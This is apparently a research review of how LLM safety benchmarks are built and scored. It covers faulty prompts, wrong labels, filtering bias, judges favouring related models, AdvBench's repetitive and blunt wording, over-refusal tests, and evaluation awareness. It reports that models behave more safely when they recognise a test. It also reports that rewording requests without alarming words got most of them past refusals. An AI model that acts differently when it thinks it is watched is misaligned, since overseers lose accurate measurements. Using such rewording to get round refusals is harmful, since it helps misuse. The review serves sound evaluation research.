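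Checkervarty measured how many examples gave a probe half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations and for detecting harmful replies, but 164 for judging whether a reply follows instructions. When a probe was trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, it needed only 7 to 11 examples for any of the three tasks, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise because instruction-following is harder to judge.

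The tasks differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others. These probes scored 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This difference accounted for 79% of the gap in data needs between instructions and the other two tasks, and for 66% when real conversations replaced generated ones.

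Checkervarty suggests a rough rule. If a task has K kinds of conversation and the transfer score is T, a mixed dataset needs about R times as many examples as a single kind would:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instructions, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, R is 3. The measured figure was about 5, so the rule gives only an approximate budget. Its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured figure for 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations and for 8 of 13 with generated ones.

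These results concern the data needed to train a probe, which can learn about one kind of harm from examples of another. A tester, however, can't assume that a model that refuses prompts about one kind of harm will refuse prompts about the rest. SafeMT's target models did far worse on financial advice than overall, and thousands more prompts about violence would not have revealed that.

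## How are faulty prompts removed, and does the checking bias the scores?

A varied set of prompts is still a poor test if many of them are faulty. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 7.5% of sound prompts, but 5% of the prompts in the test are harmless questions that it rightly answers. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 7.1% if the judge counts those answers as safe, but 12.1% (0.95 × 7.5% + 5%) if it counts them as harmful. A few bad prompts can make a fairly safe model look much worse, so dataset builders try to remove them. But the checking can also distort the scores, especially when a model's own replies determine which prompts stay in the test.

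### Common faults

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, criticised the datasets in use at the time. They wrote that model-written prompts tended to be repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not actually forbidden. The table gives some of their milder examples.

| Fault | Example | Problem for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A request to review a lease and say whether it is fair | Models answer it, as they should |
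| Vague | A request for a message that spreads fake news, on no particular subject | A harmless reply can satisfy it |
| Unanswerable | A question about whether "these symptoms" mean cancer, with no symptoms listed | No reply can be accurate |
| Repeated | 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions | One weakness counts 24 times |

Prompts written by people have some of the same faults. One is a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which Souly and colleagues hope no model has seen in training.

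Vague and unanswerable prompts distort scores more when the judge confuses willingness with help. If a model agrees to an impossible request but writes nothing useful, the judge may still record the reply as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 judges and scoring methods on about 3,500 pairs of prompts and replies, including harmful, safe, irrelevant and useless replies. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1 for ranking the harmful replies above the rest. Language-model judges tended to overrate replies that agreed to help but contained nothing useful, even when instructed to treat them as harmless.

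Souly and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared automated judges with people. Five people rated 1,361 replies, mostly to disguised requests, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Four earlier judges that worked by prompting a language model overstated harm by 0.15 to 0.35 on average, and a search for refusal phrases overstated it by 0.48. The researchers' own judge, which also scores how specific and convincing a reply is, overstated it by only 0.01.

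Small language models can give incoherent replies, which the judge may not be able to label as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that automated judges gave these models so many "ambiguous" labels that rankings by average score became unstable. The label may be correct for an incoherent reply, but it doesn't help anyone choose the safer model.

### How common are wrong labels?

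A prompt can be clear and still have the wrong label. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model argues that a text breaks a written policy, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides. The researchers also used it to look for mistakes in existing datasets. When the system flagged something that the dataset labelled as safe, three human auditors checked it, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their sample of BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers, and 14.44% in their sample of ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot.

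The true error rates could be higher, because this method misses harmless items labelled as harmful and any mistakes that the system didn't flag. They could also be lower, because the auditors may have applied a different policy from the original annotators, in which case some of the changes are disagreements about the rules.

Some wrong labels come from models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty from many test-takers' results and can reveal questions with suspicious answers. It flagged 53 items in the safety part of RM-Bench, a test for models that rate replies. Each item pairs a "good" reply with a "bad" one, and GPT-4o wrote the good replies to harmless prompts that sound alarming.

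One flagged prompt asks why brown rice can't speak correct English. The reply labelled good invented a slang meaning for the phrase, and the one labelled bad pointed out that the question made no sense, so a model that recognised the nonsense would lose a point. Some of the 53 items are not errors, because both replies were poor and the choice between them was subjective.

### Who decides what is harmful?

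Some prompts are harmful only under certain laws, so proofreading can't settle how to label them. In their study of red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues heard about several such cases in interviews with 22 practitioners. One interviewee, a researcher working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Two others were unsure whether a model had infringed copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song.

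Of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, 12 had created datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset usually inherited its definition of harm too. Two took harmful instructions from AdvBench, and another took questions from BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. A fourth used a classifier trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data and said he had inherited its definition of toxicity. The practitioners rarely questioned these definitions after adopting them.

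One exception was an interviewee who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used safety test, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright law. He may well have been right, but his scores would no longer be comparable with scores from the full set. Another interviewee favoured prompts about illegal acts over ones about fake celebrity news, which he considered less serious.

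Building a new dataset gave practitioners more control, but they still had to decide what to include. One team testing for social stigmas asked people about them, read the literature, and kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner set 22 risk categories in advance, which made the test systematic but could have missed unexpected harms. A third read real conversations and then sorted them into six types of risk. This can reveal unexpected harms, but it depends more on the researcher's judgment.

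All 22 interviewees had a computer science background, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. One said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making a poison gas were accurate. Eight reported using some human evaluation, but most interviewees mentioned no particular criteria for choosing the annotators.

The researchers invited 76 people for interviews, and 15 of the 22 who accepted were PhD students. Only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic research than about AI companies, which may have lawyers, doctors or weapons experts to consult.

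People who reuse a test may have to repair its software as well as its prompts. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code of 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of the repositories ran without changes. Two teams that fix the same code differently may run slightly different tests.

### When a model's replies decide which prompts stay

Human review is slow, so dataset builders often send candidate prompts to a model and keep or discard them based on its replies. This filtering can greatly change that model's score.

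Suppose models A and B each give harmful replies to 20% of 1,000 prompts, and A's failures are independent of B's. A tester who wants difficult prompts keeps only the 200 on which A failed. If A gives the same replies again, it fails on all 200, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. B fails on 40 of them, so its ASR is still 20%. The selection makes A look five times worse than B, although the two models are equally safe.

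Now suppose the tester instead assumes that any prompt A answered was harmless, and discards those 200 prompts. A then looks perfectly safe, with an ASR of 0% on the remaining 800. B fails on 160 of them, which is again 20%.

In practice, models tend to fail on some of the same prompts. Let p be the share of prompts on which each model fails, and r the correlation between their failures. Then B's ASR is:

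after keeping only A's failures: p + r(1 − p)

after discarding A's failures: p(1 − r)

With p = 20%, this gives:

| Correlation (r) | A's failures kept: A | A's failures kept: B | A's failures discarded: A | A's failures discarded: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The more similar B is to A, the more the filter distorts B's score too. The filter might barely affect the score of a model from an unrelated developer, but it could make a newer version of A look much better or worse than it is.

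The effect is weaker if A's replies vary from one attempt to the next, because the distortion comes from weaknesses that persist. In the extreme case, A has a 20% chance of failing any prompt on each attempt, so its ASR on the 200 prompts it failed before would be about 20% on a second attempt.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports data on how much real models' failures overlap. Seven models answered 6,000 prompts, 53% of which were labeled malicious. Of the 41,944 replies, 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. Only 509 prompts led to a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 led to harmful replies from all seven.

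If each model had failed independently at that average rate, about 1,380 prompts would have produced at least one harmful reply, and almost certainly none would have produced seven. Instead, the failures were concentrated on 509 prompts, which drew harmful replies from an average of three models each (1,535 ÷ 509). So if a tester picked one model and kept only the prompts it had failed, the other six would on average fail on at least a third of them, although their ASR on the full set was about 3.7%. If the tester discarded those prompts instead, the other models' average ASR would fall to about 2.5% or less.

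Several of the datasets in this report used such a filter. MM-SafetyBench discarded questions that GPT-4 answered precisely, which would lower GPT-4's score on the text questions. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from several major developers refused, and required each prompt to be distinct, clear and answerable by someone with an hour and an internet connection. Their final set has 313 prompts in six categories.

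That filter makes sense because Souly and colleagues wanted to measure whether disguising a request changes a model's reply, so they needed requests that models refuse when asked plainly. But the attack success rate on the plain versions would be misleading, because the researchers had already removed the prompts that those models failed to refuse.

SafeMT's filter has a similar problem. It kept existing prompts that three small models had apparently refused. Zhu and colleagues included two of those models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 4B, among the models they tested, so both probably had an advantage on those prompts. The later human review could not correct this, because a sound prompt can still favour a particular model.

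A tester can avoid the problem by having reviewers decide whether each prompt is faulty before anyone sees a model's reply. If the tester has to filter prompts based on replies, they can estimate the filter's effect by also scoring a random sample of the prompts taken before filtering.

### Can a model write a test that favours itself?

Even without a filter, a generator might write prompts that suit its own strengths. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language for all three to translate into English. The languages included Bemba and Aymara, in which the models are relatively weak. The researchers then compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests:

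self-bias = rank on its own test − average rank on the others' tests

The top rank is 1, so a negative number means a model does better on its own test. The first row below covers tests that a model wrote but a separate scoring program judged. In the second row, the model also judged the translations.

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
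| Wrote the test and judged | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

A shift of half a place is large in a ranking with only three places. When the models both wrote the tests and judged the translations, each ranked itself first, probably because a model writing in a language it handles poorly relies on a few habitual phrases, which it then translates better than the other models do.

The bias was much smaller in English chat for two of the models, at −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude. For GPT-4.1 it was −0.205, about the same as in Bemba. The chat results are probably the better guide because most safety prompts are in English, but GPT-4.1's result suggests that using a widely spoken language doesn't remove the bias for every model.

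In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They had seven models write tests in mathematics and general knowledge, then divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, so that 1 is average. Models scored 0.103 higher in mathematics and 0.058 higher in general knowledge on tests they had written themselves than on tests made by people. An average model would appear about 10% better than average on its own mathematics test.

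Most of this bias came from wrong answers in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets a point for it. The researchers estimate that these errors caused 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge. The choice of topics contributed 18% and 11%, and the style of writing 15% and 9%.

Safety tests don't have an answer key in the sense that mathematics tests do, but someone has to decide which prompts a model should refuse. If the generator does this, it might label a harmless question as harmful and later refuse it, and the tester would count the refusal as a success. The generator could also lower its own score by writing only requests that its safety training permits and then answering them. The direction of the bias is therefore harder to predict than in mathematics.

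### Do judges favour their relatives?

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so a judge may overrate answers from related models as well as its own. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own family's answers might be right. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared different judges' ratings of the same answers. Judges from four open model families repeatedly chose between two answers to an ordinary chatbot question, making 9,312 judgments in total.

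Answers from Qwen models, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a family effect of 7.6 percentage points. The effect was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Simply comparing the Qwen judge's ratings of Qwen models with its ratings of other models would have given a difference of 16 points, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

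Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and the effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for this. That doesn't prove that predictability is the cause, since something else could make the same text both more predictable and higher-scoring.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes experiments in which judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on one reply at a time, as safety judges usually do. Twelve models checked whether replies met specific requirements, such as containing no commas. A program could check the same requirements, so the researchers knew when a judge was wrong. They calculated how often each judge passed its own failed replies and divided this by how often it passed failed replies from unrelated models.

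For GPT-5, the ratio was 1.47 on following instructions, but the margin of error included no bias. The ratio was 20 on computer code, but 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct, and a ratio can become very large when mistakes are rare. Llama 4 Maverick, however, judged its own replies more harshly than others' (0.71) on medical conversations, where the researchers used a panel of models as the reference.

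The medical results also suggest that safety judgments may be particularly vulnerable to self-preference. The bias was stronger when the judge checked for something bad, which would lower the model's score, than when it checked for something good, and safety judges nearly always check for something bad.

Other studies also find that the bias depends on the model. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks with images, though relatively little in GPT-4o.

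SafeMT has this kind of overlap, because GPT-4o was both a generator and a target model, and its smaller relative GPT-4o-mini was the judge. A judge's leniency towards related models matters most when many replies are harmful and the models being compared have similar true ASRs. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful replies from unrelated models and 15% of those from its relatives, and raises no false alarms. If two models both have a true ASR of 40%, the unrelated one scores 36% and the relative scores 34%. At a true ASR of 5%, the gap is only 0.25 percentage points.

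### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Yuan and colleagues had models reword one another's questions, share lists of topics and help correct one another's answer keys. These steps alone reduced the self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests from several generators reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined test reduced it to 0.014. The bias in a simple combination fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. The full method used about 30% more tokens, which seems reasonable.

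Xu and colleagues selected the 50 texts from each model that were least like its others. Compared with a random selection, this added variety and also modestly reduced the bias from writing the test for Gemini (from −0.207 to −0.170) and GPT-4.1 (from −0.240 to −0.195). Claude's bias went from −0.053 to 0.045.

A tester can also leave the models that generate and judge the tests out of the comparison. Xu and colleagues did something close to this when they had the same three models write tests for three open models and judge the results. All three ranked the open models in the same order, although GPT-4.1 showed some bias involving Qwen3-32B. The open models were much weaker than the ones that wrote the tests, so this doesn't show that the method works for close competitors. If a tester filters prompts using a model's replies, leaving that model out of the comparison also won't fully remove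 the bias, because models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families, but the makeup of the panel still matters. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge related to one of the competing models gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

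Awuni and colleagues asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Adding these ratings to the analysis left the family effect almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the judges weren't simply recognising better answers. But the two people whose ratings the researchers used agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs.

Blind samples also have to be large to detect a lenient judge. If a judge misses 10% of harmful replies from unrelated models and 15% from related ones, a tester would need people to identify about 680 harmful replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zhu and colleagues labelled 150 replies per model, many of them safe, which is far too few to show whether their judge was lenient towards GPT-4o.

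## Do the prompts resemble real misuse, or do they only sound alarming?

A clear, correctly labelled prompt can still be something no criminal would type. If every fraud prompt in a test names the crime but real fraudsters avoid naming it, a model could refuse every prompt in the test and still help real fraudsters. AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests that Tava and many others have used, has drawn this criticism.

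### Where AdvBench came from

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 harmful requests by hand and had a helpful-only version of Vicuna, an open model, produce the rest. For each batch, they showed the model five of the 50, picked at random, and asked for ten new ones. They used the same method to extend 100 hand-written harmful statements, which form a separate part of the dataset.

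At ten requests per batch, about 50 batches would have been enough, and each hand-written example would have appeared in about five of them. The generator was therefore given the same few examples repeatedly, which may be one reason its output is repetitive. At least 470 of the 520 requests must be model-written, but this is easy to miss. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of requests for malicious code, for example, describes the AdvBench prompts as hand-curated. It also notes that only the dataset's creators decided what counted as harmful and that they reported no measure of agreement.

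AdvBench's prompts are blunt, which suited Zou and colleagues because they wanted to test an automatic way of disguising requests. Models refused nearly all of the prompts when asked plainly. Blunt prompts later suited StrongREJECT too. Other researchers have also used AdvBench to measure how safe a model is in ordinary use, but it is much less suitable for that.

Researchers have also copied from AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Souly and colleagues criticised AdvBench for its repetition, but 25 of the 313 prompts in their own StrongREJECT dataset come directly from it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) prompted a small Llama model with three AdvBench entries at a time and collected 5,000 new examples for training. *Do Language Models Know When They'll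 Refuse?* (April 2026) still used AdvBench for the 50 requests it classed as clearly harmful.

### How many different requests does it contain?

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured repetition in AdvBench. It computed an embedding for each prompt and counted the prompt as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts counted as duplicates. At 0.99, more than 11% did.

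At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. HarmBench did much better, with 16% duplicates at the same threshold, though a GSM8K sample of its size had only 3.5%.

The share of unique prompts understates how varied AdvBench is. For example, ten prompts that form five pairs of similar prompts include no unique prompts but five different requests. For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter grouped similar AdvBench prompts at a threshold of 0.9 and kept one from each group, which left 207. By that count, about 40% of the list is distinct, so an AdvBench score should have a wider margin of error than one based on 520 distinct prompts.

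The comparison with mathematics problems is also a little unfair to AdvBench. Many of its prompts open with the same few words, such as an order to write a tutorial, which raises their similarity even when their subjects differ. Two mathematics problems can require the same calculation but get different embeddings because one is about apples and the other about trains. These effects don't explain the near-copies with similarities of 0.95 and 0.99, which are better evidence of a fault.

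### Alarming words

The recurring words are also unusually blunt. Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many were "triggering cues", their term for words or phrases with openly harmful connotations that may themselves prompt a refusal. Some name a crime, while others use ordinary words that suggest guilt in context, such as a phrase saying that the user wants to avoid getting caught.

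An experiment at IBM also suggests that many test prompts can be recognized by their individual words. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the words and punctuation marks in them, not their order. The training data included prompts from AdvBench and AART. The classifier rated a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99% of the time on other prompts from the same datasets, and 95% of the time on datasets it had not seen.

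At its normal cut-off, however, the classifier caught only 62% of the harmful prompts from familiar datasets and 40% of those from new ones. It may also have relied on cues besides alarming words. The harmless prompts came largely from collections of everyday questions and tasks, so differences in subject matter would have helped it tell the two groups apart. Stock phrases in disguised requests would have helped too.

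If test prompts are full of alarming wording, a model could score well by reacting to that wording and ignoring what the user wants. When Golchin and Wetter removed such wording, refusals fell sharply, and the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT. They conclude that these datasets greatly overstate how safe models are.

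### Did the requests stay equally harmful?

That conclusion depends on the new requests being as dangerous as the old ones. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, both rewrote the requests and graded the responses. It checked whether each response served the original harmful purpose and was usable in the real world. An attack with a rewritten request counted as a success only if the response was both unsafe and practical, while an original request needed only an unsafe response. This difference in scoring works against the researchers' finding.

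Golchin and Wetter also had three experts rate 100 responses. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts about safety on 90% of them (95% confidence interval: 83% to 95%). This agreement is weaker support for the judge than it seems, because most of the responses fell into one class. If 88% of them were unsafe, a judge that called every response unsafe would have agreed with the experts on 88%.

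Still, the judge's mistakes probably can't explain the increase. Even if it were wrong about 17% of responses, the top of that interval, and every mistake were a false positive, the ASR on the rewritten AdvBench prompts would be about 70%.

It is less certain that the rewritten requests kept the purpose and details of the originals, because the experts rated responses and Golchin and Wetter report no human check of the requests. The practical value of the responses is also uncertain. The judge considered about 99% of the unsafe responses practical, but pairs of experts agreed on practicality only 77% of the time on average. A stronger test would show experts two responses, one to the rewritten request and one from a helpful-only model to the original, without saying which was which, and ask how much each would help a criminal.

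The rewriting also changed more than the alarming words, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase is due to those words. RMCBench's comparison of requests with and without keywords has a similar weakness.

Both researchers work at Labelbox, a company that sells training data and could benefit if AI developers lost confidence in free public datasets. That is a reason to look for independent confirmation. One part of the study, the count of duplicates, is easy to check because the datasets and the embedding model are public.

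### Do real attackers avoid alarming words?

Golchin and Wetter write that even minimally capable attackers rarely use such overt language, but they provide no data on how real attackers word their requests. The crowdworkers whose questions Perez and colleagues examined were often openly hostile, which is some evidence against this claim. However, unlike fraudsters, crowdworkers who insult a chatbot for money have no reason to hide anything.

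Public evidence from actual crimes is scarce. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites a terrorist attack in Las Vegas, which killed one person and injured seven, as misuse that tests made of openly harmful requests would miss. The attack shows that the problem is real, but a single case is not enough to estimate how common it is.

How common it is matters a great deal. If a share s of real harmful requests use overt wording, then:

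real-world ASR = s × (ASR on overt requests) + (1 − s) × (ASR on other requests)

Golchin and Wetter's average ASRs for AdvBench are 3.9% with the cues and 87.5% without. If those averages hold for real requests, the overall ASR is about 5% when 99% of requests are overt, 12% when 90% are, and 46% when half are. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that share, so neither average can be read as the chance that a real criminal gets help.

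### Prompts from real users

A tester who doubts that generated prompts are realistic can look for real ones in chat logs. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity by selecting prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between users and 25 models.

The researchers scored the opening response in each conversation with a hate-speech classifier and kept the 6,571 prompts whose responses scored above 0.5. They then sent these prompts to five open models and used Perspective, an automatic tool for rating abusive language, to score the new responses on six measures, including insults and threats. For each measure, they kept the 1,000 prompts with the highest average rank. Many prompts appeared on more than one list, so the final dataset has 2,546.

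Luong and colleagues compared these prompts with ones built from ToxiGen, a set of 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about minority groups. They selected ToxiGen prompts that were about as toxic as the real ones, so that neither set would draw more toxic responses just because its prompts were more toxic. The table gives the average toxicity of four models' responses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

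| Target model | Prompts from real users | Prompts from ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 24.4 | 5.3 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.9 | 18.5 |

All four models gave much more toxic responses to the real prompts than to the ToxiGen prompts. But Luong and colleagues had chosen the real prompts because they drew toxic responses, and had not selected the ToxiGen prompts that way. They also used three of the four models in the selection, which inflates those models' scores. ChatGPT's score is better evidence because ChatGPT was not used in the second step, and its score is still more than four times as high on the real prompts. However, prompts that draw toxic responses from five models are likely to draw them from a sixth.

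The dataset also mixes plain requests with disguised ones. Luong and colleagues found that five templates for getting around safeguards each appeared in more than 20 prompts, one of them in 97. The selection is based on toxic language, so it would miss a model that politely and clearly explained how to commit fraud.

Prompts from real users may not come from people planning crimes either. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models, and finds many explicit and adversarial prompts early in these sessions. The 609 dialogues in *RICoTA* (2025) come from screenshots that users of a Korean social chatbot posted online, often after testing what they could get it to say, so presumably few come from people planning crimes.

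*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied a larger collection of 2.2 million logged conversations. It included the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat collections and sessions from two hacking conventions. The study counted a conversation as an attempt at misuse if a classifier gave the user's text a toxicity score above 0.5, and as a successful attempt if the response also scored above 0.5. About 5% of the conversations counted as attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

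The researchers expected such attempts to be more sophisticated than ordinary conversations, as robbing a bank is harder than withdrawing money from one. They compared the two on 12 measures, including length, vocabulary and readability, using Cliff's delta:

δ = (chance that a random attempt scores higher) − (chance that a random ordinary conversation scores higher)

A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The average δ across all 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three were above 0.15 in size. The largest was 0.20, for the difference in length between successful attempts and ordinary conversations. If one of each were picked at random, the successful attempt would be longer about 60% of the time.

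This suggests that test prompts don't have to be elaborate to resemble what people type. It doesn't show whether attackers avoid alarming words, because a carefully worded request for help with fraud would have counted as an ordinary conversation. To find out, researchers would need to sort logged conversations by purpose, then count how many of the harmful ones contain triggering cues.

Test prompts may also be unrealistically short. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), HarmBench's plain requests average about 18 tokens (words or parts of words), while a set of prompts that a model wrote to imitate real users' tactics averages 142. Part of the difference comes from disguising the requests in the second set, but 18 tokens leave little room for the background that real users often give about themselves and what they need.

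### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

Over-refusal tests instead use harmless prompts that look dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that refuses is reacting to the word "kill" rather than the request. Over-refusal is a particular nuisance for people such as cyber defenders, who can't describe their ordinary work without alarming words.

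XSTest, one of the best-known over-refusal tests, has 450 prompts and pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. OR-Bench focuses on ambiguous requests that seem close to harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares five models on both tests and finds that a model can look well calibrated on one and refuse far too much on the other. A score from one test is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats harmless requests in general.

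The same study had two language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, judge all the replies. Their judgments matched closely on over-refusal but much less on whether a reply to a harmful prompt was harmful, probably because it is easier to see whether a programmer got an answer than to decide how dangerous an answer is.

*JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations. If a model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the subject or to particular words.

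A tester needs four sets of prompts to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of its purpose. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose | 95% | 40% |
| Harmless purpose | 30% | 1% |

Changing a request's purpose from harmless to harmful raises the refusal rate by 65 percentage points when the words are alarming and by 39 when they are ordinary, an average of 52. Changing the words from ordinary to alarming raises it by 55 points for harmful requests and 29 for harmless ones, an average of 42. The words therefore affect this model's refusals almost as much as the purpose does. A tester who used only AdvBench would see the 95% refusal rate and conclude that the model was very safe.

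Tests with harmless prompts can also show whether a safeguard is too strict. Zizzo and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, a method for blocking disguised requests, flagged many harmless prompts in XSTest and in a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions. The original evaluation of SmoothLLM had not shown this problem.

### Do models recognise the prompts as tests?

An unrealistic prompt might also give away that it is part of a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. One way they measure it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) used this method with three open models on 100 prompts from HarmBench. The reasoning mentioned a possible test for 22.9% of the prompts with QwQ-32B, 13.0% with Qwen3-32B and 7.1% with a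 smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found rates between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the test. The models were QwQ-32B and several versions of OLMo 3, another open model, and the tests included StrongREJECT. For OLMo 3, the rate was similar after each of the first two stages of safety and instruction training but much higher after the last, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers.

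*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study of Llama 3.3 70B, trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifiers correctly labelled existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model represents these prompts as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied a similar analysis to 15 models and found that the signal was stronger in larger models.

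If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the measured ASR will be too low. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, found evidence of this behaviour in 17 models. They inserted a statement into each model's reasoning saying that it was being evaluated, then measured how often its responses were safe. All the models improved on average, and QwQ-32B's share of safe responses rose from 9% to 98%. However, a model that reads an explicit statement in its reasoning may behave differently from one that only suspects a test.

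Two later studies, both from 2026 and summarised in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), conflict on whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its answers. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed such remarks in the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely, and that the remarks themselves raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5.

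Experiments by Feng and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. The team identified 5,000 neurons (individual units in the network) linked to mentions of a test and held them at their usual level. Mentions fell to 1.4% or less, and QwQ-32B also refused less often. But refusals fell even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test, and the mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop. When the team preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back. Some of these neurons therefore seem to contribute to both recognising a test and refusing a request, so the two can rise together without one causing the other.

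A model can also become less cautious when it recognises that a situation is artificial. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote pairs of harmful requests, one with realistic details and one with obviously invented details. According to *Do LLMs comply differently during tests?*, a post about the study, QwQ-32B complied with 69.7% of the invented versions and 36.2% of the realistic ones. A generator that fills its prompts with placeholder names could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is.

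**Silent recognition.** A tester can estimate how much recognition might matter. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the prompts as tests and, in the extreme case, never gives a harmful response to those. If the prompts it recognises are otherwise like the rest, then:

true ASR ≤ measured ASR ÷ (1 − w)

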